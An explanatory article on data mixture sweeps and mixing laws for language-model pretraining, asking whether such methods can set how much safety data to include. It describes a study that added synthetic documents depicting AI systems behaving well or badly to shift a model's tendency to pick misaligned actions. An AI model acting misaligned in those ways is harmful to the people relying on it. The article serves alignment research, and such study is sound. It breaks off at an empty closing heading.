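# Data mixture sweeps and mixing laws: can they set the share of safety data in pretraining?

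## What is a mixture sweep, and in what sense does it measure a dose?

Developers train a large language model on text from several sources, such as web pages, computer code, scientific papers and encyclopedias, and they have to decide how much of each to use. A mixture sweep is one way to decide. The developers train a set of models that differ only in the proportions of their training text, measure each model's performance, and fit a curve to the results to predict how a model trained on untested proportions would perform. Sweeps already help developers choose training data for general ability, but it is much less clear whether they can also be used to decide how much text about safe behaviour to include.

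### Training stages and small runs

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₀ to x_L the penalty, or loss, is

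loss = −Σⱼ log P(xⱼ | x₀, …, xⱼ₋₁)

and researchers usually report it as an average per token. Held-out loss is the same quantity on text that the developers kept out of training. Lower is better.

A source is any body of text that developers treat as one unit, such as GitHub code, and its share is the fraction of all training tokens that come from it. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training procedure that repeatedly picks a source at random, with probability equal to its share, and draws a passage from it.

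Pretraining is the first of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open model family built at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens from a smaller, more selective mixture, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. A short extension for long documents followed. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

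The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, needed about 47 days for the stages before post-training, most of them on 1,024 high-end chips. The whole project would have cost about $2.75 million at market rates. A run like this is too slow and expensive to repeat fifty times to find out whether code should make up 7% or 12% of the text. But the choice of mixture affects how well a model performs. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on different mixtures, and scores on one test of predicting a missing word ranged from 18.9 to 33.5.

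Developers therefore run the sweep on small proxy models and use the results to predict how the target model, the large one they want to train, would respond. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most such methods share. Developers train a batch of proxies on different mixtures, fit a function that predicts performance from the shares, and search that function for the best mixture. The *Olmix* proxies had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each, while the target had one billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues used even smaller proxies, and estimate that their 512 proxy runs together took about 2% of the computation of a single one-billion-parameter run.

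The saving depends on the assumption that mixtures keep roughly the same ranking as models grow. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that a proxy only approximates the main model and so inevitably introduces some bias. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews a wider range of methods for choosing training data, describes the evidence for transfer across model sizes as still limited.

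### Dose and response

A mixture sweep resembles a dose-response study in medicine, in which researchers give different groups different amounts of a drug, record an outcome, and fit a curve. Researchers learn more from the curve than from comparing the drug with no drug, because it can show where an effect begins, where it levels off, and where harm sets in.

In one of the simplest possible mixture sweeps for text, Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on two sources, GitHub code and ordinary web pages. Code made up 25%, 37.5%, 50%, 62.5% or 75% of the mixture, and each run used 30 billion tokens. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each source, the logarithm of the remainder was linear in that source's share. Five mixtures were enough to suggest a formula, which they developed into what they call a data mixing law.

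The comparison with medicine fails at one point, though. A patient who takes a larger dose need not eat less dinner. A model that gets more code, in a run of fixed length, must get less of something else. If x₁ to x_K are the shares of K sources, then

xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K = 1.

Mathematicians call the set of all points that satisfy these conditions a simplex. It is a line segment for two sources and a triangle for three. Only K − 1 of the shares can vary freely, because the last one is whatever remains. The experiment with code and web pages had one free share, so raising code from 25% to 75% also lowered web text from 75% to 25%. Its results cannot separate the benefit of more code from the effect of less web text.

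Statisticians have worked for decades with the constraint that shares must sum to one. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that data mixing has the same structure as experiments on recipes, where taste depends on the proportions of the ingredients, or on advertising, where a fixed budget is split among several channels. Sources correspond to ingredients, each proxy run is one trial batch, and the fitted function from shares to outcome is a response surface. In their simplest model, the expected loss is a weighted sum of the shares, β₁x₁ + … + β_Kx_K, so moving a small share δ from source j to source i changes the loss by δ(βᵢ − βⱼ). The effect of adding a source therefore depends on which source it replaces, and "the effect of 10% code" has no definite meaning unless we specify what the code displaced.

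Adding a very small source usually takes little from the others. Web pages made up 76.1% of the pretraining mixture of Olmo 3. If a developer gave 1% of the run to a new source and shrank all the others in proportion, each would lose a hundredth of its text, and web pages would fall to about 75.3%. A loss of this size probably wouldn't change the outcome much. It could matter more if the developer took the whole 1% from another small source. Scientific preprints made up 0.86% of the same mixture, so such a swap would remove them altogether.

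### Replacing text or adding it

The total number of tokens in a run is the sum of the counts from each source, so when one count rises, either another falls or the run gets longer. Experimenters have to choose between these, and their choice determines what they can conclude from the result.

In a replacing design, the total length stays fixed, so new text displaces other text. The sweep with GitHub code used this design, as did the quick tests that Ettinger and colleagues used to screen candidate sources for midtraining. They trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with the same model trained on 10 billion more tokens of web text alone. Both models had the same amount of training, so a difference between them reflects the effect of using the candidate text instead of more web text. A developer with a fixed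 budget needs this comparison, but it doesn't show whether the candidate helped or the displaced text had been doing harm.

In an adding design, the amount of other text stays fixed and the run grows as the studied text is added. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from the forum 4chan, which are almost entirely toxic, raising the toxic proportion from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The runs grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Li and colleagues chose this design so that a loss of clean text could not explain any damage. However, the most toxic mixture also had 28% more training than the clean one, and more training generally improves a model, so the extra length might explain part of any gain in general ability. Separating the effect of toxic data from the effect of length also requires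 comparing runs of equal length.

Both designs appear in the experiment closest to the question of safety data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. For one model they replaced text: they removed documents that discuss AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and filled the gap by sampling again from the remaining documents. That left 453.5 billion unique tokens in a run of 500 billion, so the model also saw the rest of its text slightly more often. For two other models they added 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behave well (alignment documents) for one model and badly for the other. They did not add 5 billion tokens of neutral text to their baseline. This omission matters less because the two enlarged runs were equally long, so length alone cannot explain why their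 models moved in opposite directions on the main test of behaviour.

At a dose of 1%, the two designs are nearly the same. Replacing 5 billion tokens out of 500 billion leaves 495 billion tokens of the original text, while adding 5 billion leaves all 500 billion. At 25% the difference is large, and a curve fitted to runs of one design can't be assumed to describe runs of the other.

### Share, count and repetition

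Researchers can express how much of a source a model received in three ways. The share is a fraction of the training tokens. The absolute count is a number of tokens, or sometimes of documents. The repetition count is the number of times, on average, that the model sees each piece of unique text. One identity links them. If p is the share, T the total number of training tokens, N the number of unique tokens in the source and k the repetition count, then

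tokens seen = p × T = k × N, and so p = kN / T.

Chen and colleagues use this relation as a limit, p ≤ kN/T, to stop their method from proposing a mixture that repeats a source more than k times. In their example, code makes up 5% of the available text, so training on a mixture with 40% code would go through the code eight times.

The published composition of Olmo 3's pretraining data shows how much the measures can differ. The last column below gives the tokens used divided by the tokens available.

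| Source | Share | Tokens used | Tokens available | Average repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 4.51 trillion | 8.14 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 805 billion | 972 billion | 0.83 |
| GitHub code | 6.89% | 409 billion | 137 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.56% | 152 billion | 34.1 billion | 4.5 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.86% | 50.8 billion | 21.4 billion | 2.4 |
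| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 3.69 billion | 0.68 |

Web pages have the largest share but are repeated the least, while mathematical pages have a modest share and are repeated the most. These repetition counts are averages. Within the web pages, Ettinger and colleagues discarded low-quality text and let the best text recur up to seven times.

The run with 5 billion added tokens has 505 billion in total, so the added share is 5/505, or 0.99%. If all 5 billion are unique, the repetition count is one. With only 500 million unique tokens, the developer would need ten passes through them to reach 5 billion, and with 50 million, a hundred. Tice and colleagues avoided much repetition by generating nearly 15 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens, split almost evenly between good and bad behaviour. Half of that is 5.5 billion, which matches what each enlarged model received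 across pretraining and midtraining.

A share also depends on which stretch of training it is measured against. In midtraining, Tice and colleagues added 500 million synthetic tokens to 50 billion others, again about 1%. For a variant that received synthetic text only in midtraining, the dose can correctly be described as 1% of midtraining or as 0.09% of all the tokens the base model had been trained on.

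The identity implies that when T grows and N does not, the share and the repetition count cannot both stay the same. This is a problem for anyone tuning the share of a small source on small runs. Suppose a developer owns 5 billion unique tokens of safety text. A proxy run of 3 billion tokens with a 1% share uses 30 million of them, each at most once. A target run of 5.93 trillion tokens with the same share needs 59 billion, or about twelve passes through the collection. With a single pass, the share would drop to 0.08%. A sweep that finds 1% to be the best share therefore does not show which quantity to carry over to the large model. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of data is enough to influence behaviour as training grows.

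### A small source meant to change behaviour

Mixture methods were designed with large sources in mind. Liu and colleagues sample their proxy mixtures around the natural sizes of the sources, partly to avoid overemphasizing sources with less than 1% of the tokens, which a large run would soon exhaust. Ettinger and colleagues consider a source for pretraining only if it can yield enough tokens to matter at that scale, and say that valuable small sources are "better reserved for midtraining". These rules are sensible for building a capable model, but they keep the mixtures that a safety team would most want to compare near the edge of the range that the sweeps cover.

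The outcome also differs, because mixture methods mostly minimise held-out loss or a closely related measure, such as the loss on correct answers to test questions. Ye and colleagues write the overall loss as a sum of the losses on each source, weighted by how much of the validation text comes from it. If alignment documents had a weight of 1%, a fall of 0.5 in the model's loss on them would lower the total by only 0.005. One could give those documents more weight, but a low loss on them would show only that the model predicts them well. A model can be good at predicting stories about honest machines without behaving honestly itself.

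Developers want safety data to change a model's propensity, meaning how often it chooses a certain kind of behaviour rather than whether it is capable of it. Tice and colleagues measured propensity with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. They recorded how often the model picked the misaligned action, averaged over eight ways of wording and ordering the question. This score is only useful if the model can follow the scenarios. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained with little computation often do no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so they use loss to guide their own small runs.

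It also takes a lot of compute to collect. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of chip time, which was too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat any run with a different random seed. They compared a dose of about 1% with no added documents, like a medical trial with one dose and a control group. This gives only two points, which many different curves could fit.

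## Which formulas predict loss from the shares of each source?

To estimate the loss of a mixture that a sweep did not test, researchers have to assume a formula that relates loss to the shares of each source. This assumption matters even when it is unstated. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aioli* that existing methods for choosing a mixture all amount to minimising average loss under an implicit mixing law. They also found that these methods give inconsistent results because they set the parameters of their laws inaccurately. An advantage of an explicit law is that anyone can test it on runs that were not used to fit it.

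### From two sources to many

Ye and colleagues started from the straight line in their pilot with GitHub code and web pages. For models of one size and one length of training, with r for the source's share, the line is

ln(loss − c) = a + t·r

Taking the exponential of both sides, and writing k for eᵃ, gives

loss = c + k·exp(t·r)

The constant c is the part of the loss that changing the share cannot remove. The coefficient k is the size of the removable part when the line is extended to a share of zero. The coefficient t sets how fast that part changes with the share, and is negative when more text from the source lowers the loss.

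Suppose c is 2.0, k is 1.5 and t is −3, so that loss = 2.0 + 1.5 exp(−3r). Then:

| Share of the source | Removable part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 2.16 |

Each additional 25 percentage points of share multiplies the removable part of the loss by exp(−0.75), or about 0.47. Raising the share from 25% to 50% therefore lowers the loss by 0.37, while raising it from 50% to 75% lowers it by only 0.18. One more percentage point lowers the loss by about 0.021 at a share of 25% and by about 0.005 at a share of 75%.

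Most scaling laws use a power of the variable, such as 1/r^α, rather than an exponential. Ye and colleagues avoided a power law because its predicted loss goes to infinity as the share approaches zero. In practice the loss stays moderate because models generalise from other text.

With more than two sources, Ye and colleagues needed a formula in several variables. It had to reduce to the pilot's formula when there were only two sources, and it had to treat all sources alike, so that swapping their labels changed nothing. Four candidates met both requirements. To compare them, the researchers trained each model for 30 billion tokens on a mixture of GitHub code, books and web pages. They varied the shares in steps of one eighth and excluded mixtures that would have exhausted a source, which left 32. They fitted every candidate to the same 24 mixtures and predicted the losses of the other 8.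 In the table below, K is the number of sources, and the last three columns give the average error on the 8 held-out mixtures.

| Formula for the loss on one source | Coefficients | Code | Books | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + Σⱼ kⱼ exp(tⱼrⱼ) | 2K + 1 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| c + k Σⱼ exp(tⱼrⱼ) | K + 2 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| c + k exp(Πⱼ tⱼrⱼ) | K + 2 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| c + k exp(Σⱼ tⱼrⱼ) | K + 2 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
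| Guess midway between the highest and lowest loss | none | 0.876 | 0.133 | 0.105 |

It is easy to see why the version with a product does badly. The product is zero whenever any source is absent, whatever the other shares are. The version with a sum inside the exponential was about as accurate as the one with a separate k for every source and needed fewer coefficients, so the researchers adopted it:

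lossᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢ_K r_K)

The comparison uses only eight held-out mixtures, and the margin between the two best formulas is small. Ye and colleagues note that many formulas would predict well here, because shares lie between 0 and 1 and an untested mixture usually falls among tested ones. A good fit inside the tested range is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict well outside it.

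In the general law, i labels the source on which the loss is measured and j labels a source of training text. Each pair has its own coefficient tᵢⱼ, and Ye and colleagues read a negative value as a sign that text from j helps the model predict text from i. The sign needs some care, however, because the shares sum to one. Adding the same number to every t in the formula for source i multiplies the exponential by a constant, and a smaller k cancels this exactly. Only the differences between the coefficients affect the prediction. If a developer moves a small share δ from source m to source j, the loss on source i changes by about

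(lossᵢ − cᵢ) × (tᵢⱼ − tᵢₘ) × δ

This is the replacement rule from Mao and Du's linear model with one extra factor, the remaining removable loss, so the same swap reduces the loss by less as the loss approaches its floor.

When Ye and colleagues fitted the law to five broad groups of text in the Pile, an open collection of 22 sources, the loss on a group depended mainly on that group's own share. However, adding dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and adding symbolic text such as code and mathematics raised the loss on prose. For alignment documents, these cross effects would be of most interest, although tᵢⱼ measures only an effect on loss.

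### The best mixture depends on the weights

The loss on any one source keeps falling as its own share rises, so a balanced mixture can only be best for a target that combines several sources. If sᵢ is the weight of source i in the validation text, the overall loss is the weighted sum

loss = s₁·loss₁ + s₂·loss₂ + … + s_K·loss_K

If two sources both follow the numerical curve above, with shares r and 1 − r, and their losses are weighted equally, the overall loss is lowest when both shares are 50%. It is then 2.33, compared with 2.43 when the shares are 25% and 75%.

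In this example, if a source makes up less than about 4.7% of the validation text, the predicted loss is lowest when that source's share of the training data is zero. A developer who followed the law would therefore leave out alignment documents that had a validation weight of 1%, even if they improved the model's behaviour. The exact threshold depends on the invented coefficients, but the example shows that the share recommended for a small source can depend almost entirely on the validation weight the developer gave it.

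Developers do not always know what mix of subjects their validation text contains, for example when it is a sample of user queries. For such cases, Ye and colleagues assume that the text is a blend of hidden sources and fit the weights sᵢ together with the other coefficients. In a test with five real sources, this gave smaller errors than fitting each source separately, provided the formula had at least five hidden sources. They normally use thirty. The resulting formula resembles a small neural network, and they acknowledge that its coefficients are harder to interpret.

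### Forecasting a large run from small ones

The law describes models of one size after one length of training, and fitting it directly for a large target model would take about twenty full-size runs. Ye and colleagues therefore linked three fits in a chain:

1. For every mixture and every small model size, they fit a curve of loss against training steps and extend it to the number of steps planned for the target.
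2. For every mixture, they fit a curve of these extended losses against model size and extend it to the size of the target.
3. They fit the mixing law to the losses now predicted for the target, and search it for the mixture with the lowest value.

The curves for steps and size are power laws that level off at a constant. The researchers fitted them separately because a joint fit was unstable.

The researchers tested the procedure on a target model with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The training text came from RedPajama, an open collection of web, code, book and scientific text, and the validation text came from the Pile. The proxy models had 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters, and each trained on 30 billion tokens. The researchers generated candidate mixtures by repeatedly halving the largest possible share of each source. They trained the smallest model on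 40 of these candidates, then kept the group of 20 that best predicted the losses for all 40 when they fitted the law to it.

The target model trained on the resulting mixture reached the final loss of RedPajama's default mixture in 73% of the steps. The default mixture would have needed an estimated 48% more steps to match the new mixture's final loss, though nobody continued the default run that far. The new mixture also gave a lower loss than the mixtures from DoReMi and DoGE, two methods that adjust shares while a small model trains.

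The predicted losses were somewhat lower than the real ones, but they ranked the mixtures correctly. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the curves for steps and size, and their separate checks partly support this. When they extended the step curves of 70-million-parameter models from 30,000 to 100,000 steps, the average error was 0.02, more than twice the mixing law's error on held-out mixtures for books or web pages. Extending the size curve to 410 million parameters gave an average error of only 0.003. Such errors could change which mixture is predicted to be best only if they varied between mixtures.

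At this scale, training twenty mixtures at four sizes took roughly five times as much computation as the single target run. Ye and colleagues expect the procedure to take between a fifth and a fiftieth of the target run's computation if the curves can be extended to runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the proxies. The method therefore makes sense for very large targets, which also require the longest extrapolation.

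### Finding the share that prevents forgetting

The same law can also estimate how much new text to use in continued pretraining, where developers train an existing model further on a mixture of its old text and a new source. Too much of the new source makes the model worse on the old text, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so developers want the largest share of new text that leaves the loss on the old text unchanged.

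Let L₀ be the loss on the old text before the extra training, and r the share of old text in the new mixture. Setting the two-source formula equal to L₀ and solving for r gives

r = ln((L₀ − c)/k) / t

With the coefficients used above and an L₀ of 2.4, r is about 0.44, so the old text would have to make up at least 44% of the mixture, leaving up to 56% for the new source.

Ye and colleagues tested this on a model with 70 million parameters that had been pretrained on the Pile. They trained it for another 10 billion tokens on each of four mixtures of the Pile and Python code, fitted the formula, and solved for the critical share. At that share, the loss on the Pile stayed close to its earlier value while the loss on Python fell. The experiment is small, but a developer could use the same method to estimate how much safety data can be added while general ability stays fixed. The method would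 also suit midtraining, which is a kind of continued pretraining. The developer would still need a measure of how the safety data affects the model's behaviour.

### Adding training length and model size to the formula

A chain of three fits lets errors accumulate. Other researchers have put more of the variables into one formula.

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, combined a source's share with the length of training. They trained models of about 280 million parameters for up to 200,000 steps, or roughly 100 billion tokens, and recorded the loss on every source after each 5 billion tokens. When they plotted loss against share with both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points formed straight lines, which indicates a power law. Longer training shifted these lines without changing their slope, so the two effects multiply:

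lossᵢ = (Aᵢ / rᵢ^αᵢ) × (Bᵢ / s^βᵢ + Cᵢ)

Here s is the number of steps, and Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Cᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ are fitted separately for each source. For the 22 sources of the Pile, the law has 110 coefficients. The exponential law of Ye and colleagues needs 528, and those apply to only one training length.

BiMix needs so few coefficients because the loss on a source depends on that source's share and not on the shares of other sources. The formula therefore can't represent text from one source helping or harming the prediction of text from another. Under BiMix, adding alignment documents could lower the loss on alignment documents, but it would change the loss on any other source only by reducing that source's share.

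Ge and colleagues report an average relative error below 0.2%, but on an easy test. They fitted the formula to each run up to the last measurement, then predicted that measurement, which came 5 billion tokens later on the same mixture. In a harder test, they fitted the formula to four mixtures and predicted the loss on two others. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when predictions are perfect, averaged 0.97 across the sources of the Pile (0.79 for the worst source) and 0.99 across the seven sources of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They calculated R² over the course of each run, so part of the score reflects the ordinary fall of loss during training, which has little to do with the mixture.

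Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, went further and included model size. They started from the Chinchilla law, a standard formula for the loss of a model with S parameters after T training tokens:

loss = E + A/S^α + B/T^β

Their additive law inserts one term for the mixture:

loss = E + 1/(C₁r₁^γ₁ + … + C_K r_K^γ_K) + A/S^α + B/T^β

The mixture term contains neither S nor T, so the best shares are the same for every model size and every length of training. As Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, this amounts to assuming that mixtures keep their ranking as runs grow. Shukor's team also fitted a joint law, in which A and B are themselves functions of the shares:

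A = (a₁r₁ + … + a_K r_K)^γ_A, and B = (b₁r₁ + … + b_K r_K)^γ_B

Under the joint law, the best mixture can change with model size and training length. With seven sources, the additive law has 19 coefficients and the joint law has 33 for each kind of text on which researchers measure the loss.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens of SlimPajama. They used the fitted laws to predict the losses of 3-billion-parameter models on new mixtures. The average relative error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law. The joint law always fits the small runs at least as well, because it contains the additive law as a special case. But on the larger models, the additive law was more accurate for five of the seven sources. The joint law had the lower average error mainly because of Wikipedia,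 where its error was 2.09% and the additive law's was 4.45%.

These percentages can make the predictions look better than they are, because most of a model's loss does not depend on the mixture. At a loss of 2.5, an error of 1% is 0.025. In the three-source experiment with code, books and web pages, the losses on web pages were so close together that the midpoint guess missed by only about 0.10. An error has to be small compared with the differences in loss between mixtures, which a small percentage error does not guarantee.

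In a more practical test, Shukor and colleagues checked whether the fitted law led to a good model. They trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. One used the shares that the additive law predicted would give the lowest average loss on the training sources. Another used the shares predicted to minimise loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset for aligning models that was not among the training sources. The other two used equal shares and SlimPajama's default shares. On MMLU, a knowledge test with four answer options per question, the mixture tuned for OpenHermes scored 37%, the one tuned for average loss 32%, equal shares 30%, and the default shares 25%, which is no better than chance.

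So the target text doesn't have to be part of the training mixture. A developer could in principle choose the shares of web text, code and books to make a model better at predicting alignment documents, without training on any of them. However, the OpenHermes result concerns ability, and the experiment did not measure how the models behaved.

About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the law for four sources, and about 20 for six or eight. Shukor and colleagues saved further effort by holding the learning rate constant, which let them use measurements from many points within one run. A check with the more usual falling learning rate gave similar errors and nearly the same optimal shares. Even so, the small language-model runs together used about four times the computation of one of the 7-billion-parameter runs.

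They also set a minimum share of 10% for each source in the mixtures they chose for fitting, and assumed that no source repeats. With seven sources, no share could then exceed 40%. Safety data at 1% of the mixture would fall below that range.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that the exponential law needs an additional set of runs before it can be applied to larger models, and proposes a law that takes model size into account. Mixtures chosen with this law took less compute to find than those from earlier methods and scored higher on benchmarks, in models with up to 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active per token).

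### A theory of why loss follows the shares

These researchers all chose their formulas because they fitted the data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) instead derives a formula from assumptions about what text contains and how models learn it.

Dai and Zheng treat each source as a list of skills, or units of knowledge, whose frequencies follow a power law. Different sources share the common skills, such as basic grammar, logic and arithmetic, but each has its own rare ones. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, and it learns those that reduce its training loss most. They assume that it has enough capacity for all the shared skills, so only the remaining capacity is divided among the sources' rare skills.

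Let xᵢ be the number of skills the model learns from source i. The skills it fails to learn leave a loss of cᵢ/xᵢ^bᵢ, where bᵢ depends on how quickly the skills become rare. Training minimises the sum of these losses, weighted by the shares, within the limit on total capacity. At the best division, one more unit of capacity must be worth the same in every source, so

rᵢbᵢcᵢ / xᵢ^(bᵢ+1) has the same value for all i.

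If two sources differ only in their shares, b equals 1, and the shared skills are ignored for simplicity, capacity divides in proportion to the square roots of the shares. Shares of 80% and 20% divide it two to one. Shares of 99% and 1% divide it about ten to one, so the source with 1% of the text still receives about 9% of the capacity. More capacity for one source leaves less for the others, so the loss on one source can depend on the shares of others even when their specialised text has nothing in common.

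By itself, this model has an implausible consequence. If a developer wants the lowest loss on a target with certain weights, training on exactly those weights already divides the capacity in the best way. The training mixture should then always match the target, and experiments have often found otherwise. Dai and Zheng therefore add a source of error: even for a skill within its capacity, a model learns imperfectly if it has seen too few examples. They analyse this in a linear regression that sees each example once, and derive

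lossᵢ ≈ cᵢ/xᵢ^bᵢ + Aᵢ/(T·rᵢ)^aᵢ + Eᵢ

where T is again the number of training tokens and Eᵢ is a loss that no training can remove. The middle term moves the best mixture towards sources that are harder to learn.

If the theory is right, a dose of safety data needs to be described by both its share and its token count. The formula's capacity term depends on the shares, while the middle term depends on T·rᵢ, the number of tokens drawn from source i. Two runs with the same share of safety text but different lengths would differ in how well the model learned that text, and two runs with the same count but different shares would differ in how much capacity the model gave it.

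The proof covers a simplified linear model, not the transformers used in language models. It also requires every share to stay above a fixed floor, such as 1%. Real sources surely have some rare skills in common, so Dai and Zheng tested the effect of this on simulated data. The fit remained accurate with up to 40% overlap in rare skills.

Their main evidence comes from 64 one-billion-parameter language models that Liu and colleagues had trained for *RegMix* on different mixtures of 17 sources. Dai and Zheng fitted six formulas to some of these models and predicted the losses of the others. The RegMix row gives the results for the general-purpose regression from that paper.

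| Law | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error | Coefficients for 17 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, with capacity and learning error | 1.53% | 0.034 | 85 |
| Theory, with capacity only | 2.06% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Additive law | 2.21% | 0.052 | 595 |
| BiMix, at one training length | 2.96% | 0.144 | 34 |
| RegMix | 6.48% | 0.136 | 289 |
| Exponential law | 6.99% | 0.059 | 323 |

The full theory gives the smallest error on both measures, with about a seventh as many coefficients as the additive law. The order of the others is less certain. The exponential law comes last on relative error, but on absolute error it nearly equals the additive law and does much better than BiMix. The additive law also has 35 coefficients per source, which leaves fewer than two mixtures for each coefficient. Dai and Zheng dropped cases where a source's share was zero for formulas that divide by a power of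 the share, including their own, so the six laws may not have been tested on exactly the same cases.

In four comparisons, the mixture chosen with the full theory also gave the best held-out result. Dai and Zheng then fitted the theory to models with 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, and used it to calculate the best mixture for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. This mixture beat both the best mixture at the smaller scale and the one from the additive law. In another test, they fitted the theory only to models with 122 million parameters and chose a mixture for a model with one billion. That mixture did as well as one from an additive law fitted partly to runs at the larger scale. These tests measured loss on the kinds of text in the training mixture, and Dai and Zheng leave other text and practical tasks to future work.

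## How do DoReMi, RegMix and their successors choose a mixture?

A mixing law predicts how well a model trained on a given mixture will perform. To choose a mixture, a developer must also decide what to measure, how many small models to train, and how far to trust the predictions. The 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues describes this choice as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on a given mixture, and the outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained model performs best. Practical methods all approximate some part of this nested problem.

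### Raising the weight of sources that lag behind

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, chose a mixture with only two small runs. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size. After every batch, compare its loss on each source with the reference model's loss, and raise the weight of the sources where the proxy is furthest behind.
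3. Average each source's weight over all the steps of the proxy run.
4. Train the large model on text drawn in the averaged proportions.

The excess loss is the proxy model's loss minus the reference model's. The subtraction matters because some text is hard to predict however long a model trains on it. A list of random passwords would have a high loss under both models, so its excess loss would be small. In tests with 280-million-parameter models, Xie and colleagues found that using the excess loss gave higher accuracy than using either model's loss alone.

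The method looks for the proxy that does best on its worst source:

min over θ, max over α: Σᵢ αᵢ × (Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference))

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters, αᵢ is the weight of source i, and Lᵢ is the average loss per token on that source. For any given proxy, the sum is largest when all the weight sits on the source with the highest excess loss. Lowering that maximum means improving the worst source. In practice the algorithm alternates small steps on the two sides. With K sources, each step changes the weights as follows:

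αᵢ′ = αᵢ × exp(η × λᵢ)

new αᵢ = (1 − c) × αᵢ′ / (α₁′ + … + α_K′) + c/K

λᵢ is the excess loss on the current batch, counting tokens as zero where the proxy model's loss is lower than the reference model's. Xie and colleagues use a step size η of 1 and set c to 0.001 to keep every weight slightly above zero.

Suppose two sources each have a weight of 50%, with excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1. One step moves the weights to about 55% and 45%. Ten steps with the same excess losses would move them to 88% and 12%. The weights usually don't become this uneven because each source's weight also multiplies its part of the proxy's training loss. The proxy therefore learns more from the source with the higher excess loss, which reduces that excess loss.

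In the main experiment, the two small models had 280 million parameters and the target had 8 billion. The small runs took 8% of the target's computation. The target scored an average of 6.5 points higher than a model trained on the Pile's default mixture over five tasks, most of them question answering. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was also lower on all 22 sources, including those whose share had fallen.

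The shares DoReMi chooses can change with the size of the proxy model. Most of the extra weight went to Pile-CC, a broad sample of web pages, with 280-million-parameter models, but mainly to OpenWebText, a different web collection, with one-billion-parameter models. Both mixtures gave the 8-billion-parameter target model a lower loss than the default on every source. Its average loss was 1.40 with the smaller proxy's mixture, 1.54 with the larger proxy's and 1.64 with the default. Xie and colleagues suspect that there may be several local optima, so a share from a single DoReMi run is better read as one workable choice than as an estimate of the best amount.

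### An objective made only of loss

DoReMi can raise the weight of a source of any size if the proxy model's loss on it is higher than the reference model's, whereas a small source has almost no influence on a weighted average of losses. On the Pile, DoReMi raised philosophy papers from 0.27% of the mixture to 2.7%, and YouTube subtitles from 0.42% to 5.0%.

But the algorithm uses only the losses on a source's tokens to set its share. Tice and colleagues moved models in opposite directions with two sets of synthetic documents, one about good AI behaviour and the other about bad. If the two sets were equally easy to learn, DoReMi would assign the same share to whichever one a developer included. It would also lower that share once the proxy had caught up with the reference model, whether or not the documents had yet changed the model's behaviour. Synthetic documents on a narrow theme are probably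 easy to predict, so their share might well fall towards the minimum, which is c/K, or about 0.005% with 22 sources.

DoReMi uses no downstream tasks to choose a mixture, which Xie and colleagues present as an advantage because tuning on particular tasks risks overfitting to them. On the dataset behind Google's GLaM model, the shares from two rounds of DoReMi performed as well as shares that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. This approach works when low loss across all sources goes along with high task scores, but a developer cannot assume that low loss also goes along with the desired behaviour.

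### Many small runs and a regression

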